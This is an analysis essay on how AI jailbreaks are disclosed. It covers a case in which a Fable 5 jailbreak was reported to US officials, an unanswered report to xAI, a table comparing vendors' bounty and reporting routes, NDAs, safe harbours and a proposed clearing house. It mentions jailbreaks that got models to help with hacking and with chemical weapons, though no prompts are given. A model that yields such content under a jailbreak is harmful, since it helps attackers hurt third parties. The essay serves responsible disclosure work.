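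The main argument against telling officials early is that their response may do more damage than the flaw. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair their software. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the powers behind it were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. A presidential order of 2 June had called for a clearinghouse for reports of software vulnerabilities, but the government was still setting it up. Jassy's warning therefore went to a cabinet member instead of to technical staff who would have tested it.

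Telling one government about a flaw also gives it power over users in other countries. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. They lost access because of a decision in Washington.

Developers could also abuse this kind of disclosure, because the case shows that a call to the right official may help remove a competitor's best product within a day or so. Amazon's large investment in Anthropic makes that motive unlikely here, but the next caller may have no such investment. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

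A more familiar objection is that intelligence agencies like to leave flaws unfixed so they can exploit them. This is a serious worry for ordinary software, and the NSA both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. It matters less for jailbreaks, because an agency that wants an AI model without safeguards can ask the developer for one.

Someone who finds a jailbreak should tell a government before a fix exists if the jailbreak could help attackers harm other people and officials could help protect those people. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Amazon's finding did not meet that test, though it may well have seemed to in the first two days. Even then, Amazon could have gone to CAISI with the written report and Anthropic's reply. Waiting a day for that reply would have done little harm unless attackers were already using the technique.

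### When executives hold the finding

The researchers who found the jailbreak barely appear in the published accounts. They seem to have been testing Fable 5 as part of their jobs, so Amazon had a fair claim to decide what happened to the result. Once they had reported it internally, Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, could take it to anyone he liked. Google DeepMind's managers, by contrast, reportedly blocked their researchers' paper on ChatGPT. Jassy spread the finding further and faster than most researchers would have, and it is unclear whether the Amazon researchers wanted him to.

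A vendor can also spread a finding. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Moussouris, who described the technique in a public post before Anthropic had a fix. Fable 5 was offline by then, so nobody could use the technique on it, but Moussouris wrote that the same requests work on every capable model. Her post was harmless if she was right that the requests were harmless, but if the officials were right, she had published a working jailbreak.

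A finding can also lose its caveats as it passes from person to person. Moussouris said the researchers had also tried one of Anthropic's Opus models, so their report may already have contained part of the comparison Anthropic later relied on. Herrera and Nolan do not mention that comparison in their account of the call to Bessent. Axios reported that Amazon shared a written report with officials, while Anthropic at first complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

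Researchers can't control what their chief executive does, but they can make their findings harder to misreport. They could begin the report with its limits, such as "We have not shown that Fable 5 finds flaws that other models miss." They could send the vendor the same document on the same day and record the time. They could also ask that one of them join any call in which an executive briefs officials. An employer could turn these steps into rules before the next finding, when nobody yet knows whose product will have the flaw.

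If an executive exaggerates anyway, the researchers have little recourse. They could lose their jobs for correcting the chief executive in public, and they can't correct the record privately unless they know what the executive said. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Researchers may hesitate to write a report that they expect will get a partner's product shut down.

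Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. The US government is therefore now likely to learn of serious jailbreaks reported only to Anthropic, including through the programme it has opened for Fable 5.

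## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and on what terms

Amazon's researchers could quickly warn Anthropic, their employer's partner. Rich Barton-Cooper, an outsider who found a jailbreak affecting several companies in 2025, had to look for an email address. Vendors now offer some better ways to report jailbreaks, but most come with conditions that a developer's employee may find harder to accept than an outsider would.

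### An outsider's report to xAI

Barton-Cooper found the jailbreak in September 2025 while building a tool for another research project. Within about three days, he confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He decided to warn the developers instead of publishing it.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes problems with its models from its bug bounty and asks people to email a safety address instead. He wrote to that address in October and attached screenshots, including the redacted evidence about a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he got an automated reply and nothing more.

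Somebody at xAI may still have read the message. The company's newer models resist this jailbreak much better than the one he first attacked, but xAI has not confirmed that his report contributed to the improvement. A finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the vendor is working on a fix, and so can't judge when it is safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may stay silent because they fear leaving evidence for a lawsuit. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability in cases of mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. But OpenAI is not the company that failed to reply, and an understaffed inbox would explain the silence equally well. Ignoring an email is also a poor legal defence, because the sender still has a dated copy.

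The two men found that they needed personal contacts on the right teams to get other developers' attention. In 2026 Barton-Cooper published his test results without the prompt and offered a fuller version to affected developers and government safety institutes. By then some vendors had fixed the flaw, while others had released new models that were still vulnerable.

### The routes at six companies

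Anthropic has the most routes for reporting a jailbreak, with five. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the finding secret. Anyone can report the same type of jailbreak through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. For other jailbreaks, its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one email address, and its May 2026 bug bounty policy gives another. Anthropic opened the fifth route, for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking, after the government forced the model offline.

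OpenAI's main route for reporting jailbreaks is a private biology programme. In July, the company made the programme permanent and doubled its top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). In March, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as attackers hijacking a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Most jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope.

The table also covers four other vendors. The entries for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Fable 5 programme are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The Microsoft entry is based on the rules Microsoft published for a Copilot bounty in early 2026.

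| Route | What it accepts | Who can use it | Payment | NDA | Publishing and telling other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, biology form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | No terms given |
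| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | Anyone | None | No | Publication after agreeing the date; free to tell other affected vendors |
| Anthropic, email | Any jailbreak | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | No separate terms for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety test | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Yes | An earlier round's NDA covered all findings |
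| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Jailbreaks only in exceptional cases | The public | Case by case | None mentioned | No terms given |
| Google, feedback inside the product | Complaints about particular answers | Users | None mentioned | None mentioned | No terms given |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its programme | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI, email | Problems with its models | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | No terms given |
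| Microsoft, security portal | Harmful content, labelled "AI derived harm" | Anyone | Usually none | None mentioned | No separate terms for harmful content |

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to choose between a reward and the freedom to publish. The two programmes with large rewards require an NDA, while the Fable 5 programme has no NDA and pays nothing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that people who can't find a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it to criminals. That risk is a reason to pay them, but not to require an NDA, which doesn't make criminals any less likely to outbid the vendor.

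The paid programmes are also narrow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies mention only biology in their public descriptions. Screenshots about a chemical weapon, like those Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, would not by themselves earn a reward from either company. He would have had to show that the same jailbreak got the model to answer the company's biology questions.

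Researchers outside the bounty programmes can safely report a biology jailbreak through Anthropic's public form, and Anthropic's policies invite reports of other jailbreaks by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that such researchers have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving these weapons. Their complaint is fairer if it is about what happens after a report is sent. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days, but the same policies exclude jailbreaks from their scope, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them.

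Google's routes are the least suitable for reporting a serious jailbreak. When the two men tried them, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to describe a method that works on many questions, and Google does not guarantee that it will act on the form. The button flags a single bad answer, so Google would have to work out for itself that the same method unlocks hundreds of others.

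Microsoft has improved its reporting process since its security team closed Shane Jones's case in 2023. It now tells people who find harmful content to report it through its security portal, which has a category for it. Even under this process, Jones would probably not have received a reward, because the Copilot bounty normally excludes offensive or inaccurate content and was open only to participants in a month-long hacking event.

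### Who decides how serious it is?

In every programme that publishes its terms, the vendor judges how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic awards its biology bounties according to an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". A finder who thinks a reward is too low can't check it against the rubric, and the NDA prevents them from asking the public to judge.

The Fable 5 programme is better in this respect because Anthropic has published its draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. A finder can argue about a particular criterion, although Anthropic still reviews the report.

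Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to apply. They also want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. This is a sensible compromise, since the developer keeps control of its product but can't repeatedly downgrade reports without people noticing. For biology, the published rubric would have to leave out the test questions, which may be sensitive and would be useless as a test once developers could train their models on them.

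### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Developers that exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties usually do so because jailbreaks can't be fixed like ordinary bugs. OpenAI wrote in an older version of its bounty rules that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google similarly says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

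Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 also shows that a vendor can act on a single report. Even if vendors can't fix jailbreaking in general, that is a poor reason to refuse a report of a jailbreak they could block.

OpenAI no longer seems fully convinced by its old argument either, since it now pays up to $50,000 for a single jailbreak. The private programme is easier to run than an open one because everyone attempts the same test, and each jailbreak either passes or fails. An open programme would attract many trivial reports, such as OpenAI's examples of a model using rude language or repeating what anyone could find with a search engine. A vendor could deal with these by accepting only jailbreaks that work on a short list of dangerous subjects, as Anthropic does with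 its public form.

OpenAI's (2025) policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws, excludes jailbreaks. Customers can look up an ordinary flaw in software that OpenAI distributes and see whether a fix exists, but they have no equivalent list for jailbreaks.

### Secrecy before and after a fix

Vendors have a good reason to want a flaw kept secret until it is fixed, because secrecy can protect users. OpenAI gives this reason for asking people who report ordinary flaws to keep them private, and then works with them on a publication date. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

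The biology NDAs last longer than this reason requires. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put all prompts, answers, findings and communications from an earlier round of the company's programme under the NDA.

After a vendor fixes a jailbreak, the finder could still reveal that it existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took, while withholding the prompt and the harmful answers. Vendors could make a better argument than they do for keeping the prompt and answers secret permanently. The jailbreak may still work on another company's model, or on the same model after small changes, and the answers stay harmful after a fix.

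Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that would require a finder to keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let them describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. The finder could also notify governments and other affected vendors. They quote Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege" of telling a company about its flaws. A $50,000 payment is one obvious reason, but some people evidently don't find it sufficient. They also cite a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology programme but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments don't show how many good testers NDAs deter.

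The secrecy is also one-sided, because the terms of Anthropic's biology bounty let the company share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely for its safety research, model development and related purposes, without further obligation to them. Anthropic could therefore warn OpenAI about a jailbreak even though the person who found it may not.

Anthropic's general policy gives finders much more freedom to warn other vendors. Anthropic encourages them to report separately to each affected company and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. But it also asks them not to reveal a flaw in its own systems to any third party until it has confirmed in writing that they may. A finder can follow both rules by telling OpenAI that a jailbreak works on ChatGPT without mentioning Claude. A finder who has signed the biology NDA probably can't rely on the general policy,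 and should get written consent to warn other vendors before submitting anything.

Gleave has interests in this debate. FAR.AI, the non-profit he runs, tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and also works for the EU's AI Office. He once worked briefly at Google DeepMind. He depends on developers' cooperation and so has a reason to be gentle with them, which makes his criticism of OpenAI more credible than a competitor's would be. But he and Barton-Cooper also want independent organisations to receive and grade jailbreaks, and FAR.AI could be a strong candidate for some of that work. They disclose these ties in the notes under their article, which Barton-Cooper co-wrote in a personal capacity.

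### What an employee gains and loses

A developer's employee needs a public reporting form less than an outsider does. Someone at Google DeepMind is likely to know people at OpenAI, or to have a colleague who does, and a message from a known researcher gets more attention than one from a stranger to a safety inbox. The DeepMind team got OpenAI to cooperate with its 2024 study, whereas xAI did not reply to an email from Barton-Cooper.

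This advantage has limits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, with its many contacts, has to argue with developers about severity. A vendor may be more skeptical of a report from a competitor's employee if it suspects that the competitor wants to embarrass it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in the description of its biology bounty whether a rival's employees may take part, and neither mentions its own staff or its partners' staff. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation, so it can turn down a competitor's employee without a public rule. Microsoft leaves the question to its general bounty terms.

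A vendor has reasons to exclude each group from its bounty. Its own staff already have a duty to report flaws, and a reward might tempt them to delay reporting one. Partners may know things about a model before other participants do. A rival's employee would get a close look at the vendor's defences. Anthropic, for example, gives participants free access to a version of its latest model with the current filters. These are reasons to limit the bounty, but not to refuse a report. If a rival's employee finds a dangerous jailbreak, the vendor should want to know about it, whether or not it pays for the report.

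The NDA is a bigger problem for employees than for outsiders. Suppose an OpenAI engineer joins Anthropic's biology bounty at home and finds a jailbreak that also works on ChatGPT. Without Anthropic's consent, the engineer may be unable to warn their own employer. If Microsoft's 2010 rule on reporting flaws to its central team covers jailbreaks, a Microsoft engineer who found one in the same bounty couldn't obey both the rule and the NDA.

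An employee acting for the company may have to give up the reward anyway. OpenAI states in its outbound disclosure policy that it generally won't take part in bug bounties and prefers to write to the vendor's security team. This avoids both the NDA and the awkwardness of taking a competitor's money. OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but when the product is a rival's, it means more people inside OpenAI learn of the flaw.

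A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to help with hacking is the easiest kind for an engineer testing at home to report. They can do so without an NDA and can tell any other affected vendor, including their employer. A jailbreak of OpenAI's model on biology is harder to report because the obvious route is the private bounty. The engineer could ask a contact at OpenAI how to report it without joining the bounty. In either case, the report should name the engineer's employer, and a later publication should mention any reward from the vendor, since a bounty is a financial interest too.

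### A safe harbour for testers

Some vendors already offer a safe harbour, though it may not cover people who look for jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so a finder can't be sure that the promise applies to jailbreaks. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. The promise does not mention account closure, which is a likelier punishment than a lawsuit and would stop the research immediately.

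Under an older and clearer version of its bounty rules, OpenAI would not accept jailbreaks through the bounty but expressly extended its safe harbour to research on model problems. A vendor can therefore decline to pay for jailbreaks and still protect the people who look for them.

A rival's employee could also lose Anthropic's protection because testers must agree that they are testing "for the sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic. An engineer who also hopes to learn something useful for their own employer's model arguably has a second purpose. Anthropic could settle this by stating that rivals' employees qualify if they report the flaw promptly, but it still couldn't protect them from their own employer. For example, a safe harbour from OpenAI would not have helped Jones when Microsoft made him delete his letter.

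### One report for several vendors

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models currently has to write four reports. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

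Longpre and colleagues built an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. The finder answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the tool then shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are compulsory. The tool produces a report in a standard format that computers can read, which the finder can send to several developers and coordinating bodies at once, or download and send privately.

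The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and one of the authors works at Google. This makes developers more likely to accept the reports, though it doesn't oblige them to act. Some possible recipients publish the incidents they receive, so sending a working prompt to all of them would save time but defeat the purpose of an embargo. A finder with an unfixed jailbreak therefore needs to choose recipients carefully.

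There is little evidence yet of how much people use FLARE-AI to report jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues describe an early demonstration version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave date its release to July 2026. They write that it can pass reports to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, but that the project depends on developers choosing to engage.

### A neutral clearing house

CERT/CC has handled ordinary software flaws since 1988. It takes reports from finders, contacts the affected vendors, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory after the fix. No vendor can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks, which would work as follows:

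- A finder submits the jailbreak once, at any time of year, after an identity check.
- The clearing house grades it on a scale written with all the leading developers, and asks outside specialists to check the most dangerous answers.
- It warns every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same moment, and sets a limited embargo.
- After the embargo, it helps the finder publish, pays a reward from a fund that developers contribute to, and releases statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

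The clearing house does not exist yet. It would solve part of Barton-Cooper's problem with xAI, because the finder would know that the report had arrived even if the vendor ignored it. It couldn't force the vendor to fix the model, and ending the embargo on an unfixed universal jailbreak might be too dangerous. It could still announce that the vendor had missed the deadline.

The plan has other weaknesses. A collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves. Developers would pay for the rewards and help write the scale, so they could pressure the clearing house by threatening to withdraw. Telling governments and vendors at the same time would also have been risky in the Fable 5 case, where officials acted before anyone had agreed how serious the flaw was. The clearing house could reduce that risk by finishing its assessment first, but this would delay the warning to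 vendors unless it told them earlier.

A clearing house might help developers' employees more than outsiders. After checking a finder's identity, it could tell the vendor that the finder worked for a competitor without giving the finder's name. The pseudonym that Tavis Ormandy recommended would not reveal that connection. The clearing house would also remove the employer's head start by warning all the vendors at the same time, unless the employee had already told the employer.

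### What developers already share

Developers have one arrangement of their own for sharing jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed a severity scale in November, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its member firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to routinely use it to share jailbreaks and the data and methods that help block them.

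Outsiders can't use this channel directly, so a jailbreak they report to OpenAI reaches Anthropic through it only if OpenAI shares it. Employees of member companies are better placed, because their own company can pass the finding to the other members. But a company may be slower to share a jailbreak that also works on its own model, at least until it has a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement, but give no figures themselves. The agreement's existence is therefore much better documented than its effect. The members could change that without revealing any prompts by publishing how many outsiders' reports they passed on each year and how long they waited before doing so.
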